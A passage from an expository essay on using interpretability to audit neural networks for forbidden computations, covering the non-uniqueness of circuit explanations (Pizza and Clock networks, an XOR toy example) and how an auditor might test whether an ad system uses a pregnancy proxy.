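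In the networks, each cluster of neurons acts like one remainder. One cluster in a Pizza network responds to numbers about four apart, which narrows the possible answers to a roughly evenly spaced set. Other clusters use other spacings, and together the clusters leave only one possible answer. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network. It also reports that, after a suitable renumbering of the inputs, the Pizza network's neurons look almost identical to those of a simpler kind.

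Both papers can be right, since they describe the networks at different levels of detail. A rule against multiplying the inputs would forbid the Clock and allow the Pizza, while a rule against combining approximate remainders would forbid both. The statement of the forbidden function has to specify the level of detail it concerns, because an auditor has no other way to tell which kind of rule applies.

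### Several explanations of one network

A single network may still have more than one explanation, even at a fixed level of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Researchers can look for an explanation by first finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the whole network's behaviour, and then interpreting it. They can also start from an algorithm and look for activations that behave like its steps.

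Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal test, meaning that changing the network's activations had the effects each algorithm predicted. A single algorithm could also match different sets of activations in the same network.

An even simpler example shows how this can matter to an auditor. A network receives two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each 0 or 1, and should switch on when exactly one of them is 1. It computes

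$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x + y - 1),$$

and switches on if $h_1 - 2h_2$ exceeds 0.5. On one interpretation, $h_1$ counts the active inputs and $h_2$ corrects the result when there are two. On another, $h_1$ records whether *at least one* input is active, $h_2$ records whether both are, and the network switches on if the first is true and the second is not. A researcher can copy $h_1$ or $h_2$ from any run into any other, and both interpretations will predict the result correctly. The network breaks a rule against counting on the first interpretation and obeys it on the second.

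The count is present in $h_1$, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and an auditor could object on that basis. But copying a 2 in place of a 1 never changes whether the network switches on, so only the distinction between zero and more than zero affects the output through $h_1$. The verdict depends on whether the rule requires the whole count to affect the output.

Méloux and colleagues worked with tiny networks and simple tasks, so their results don't show how many explanations a large network's behaviour allows. A richer task might rule out more explanations, but a larger network also offers many more. They mention a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. This would narrow the choice but wouldn't guarantee that only one explanation remains.

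### How far internal structure settles the question

Internal evidence can distinguish programs that no amount of querying could tell apart. The auditor can also change part of the system's internals. If the advertisements change as a result, that is much better evidence that the system uses that part than a correlation would be. On this view, a surrogate test is a substitute for looking inside, and the internal result should prevail when the two disagree.

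The opposing view is that the verdict depends on how the auditor divides the system into parts. The small tree contained a perfect proxy when it tested for vitamins and lotion together, but no proxy when it tested for them separately. An auditor can divide a neural network in far more ways, and a flexible enough search could construct a pregnancy estimate from almost any network that processes purchases, whether or not the network uses one.

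The first view seems right when the system's own design fixes the division. If one component of the retailer's system writes a pregnancy score to a database and another reads it to choose advertisements, an auditor can find the score without interpreting anything. For neural networks, the second view is closer to the truth, but an auditor can still limit the freedom it describes by choosing what kind of part to examine before looking, then running the same search on control networks, some deliberately trained to use pregnancy and some not. If the search finds "pregnancy" equally often in both groups, finding it in the retailer's system is no evidence against the retailer.

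Damage to almost any part of a network changes its output somehow, so the auditor should also check that the intervention has a specific effect. Setting the suspected quantity to "pregnant" should produce the advertisements that pregnant customers receive. If the surrogate test found a gap, holding that quantity constant and repeating the test should close most of it. If the gap stays open, the auditor has found either the wrong part or only one of several that use pregnancy. No one has tried this sequence in an audit.
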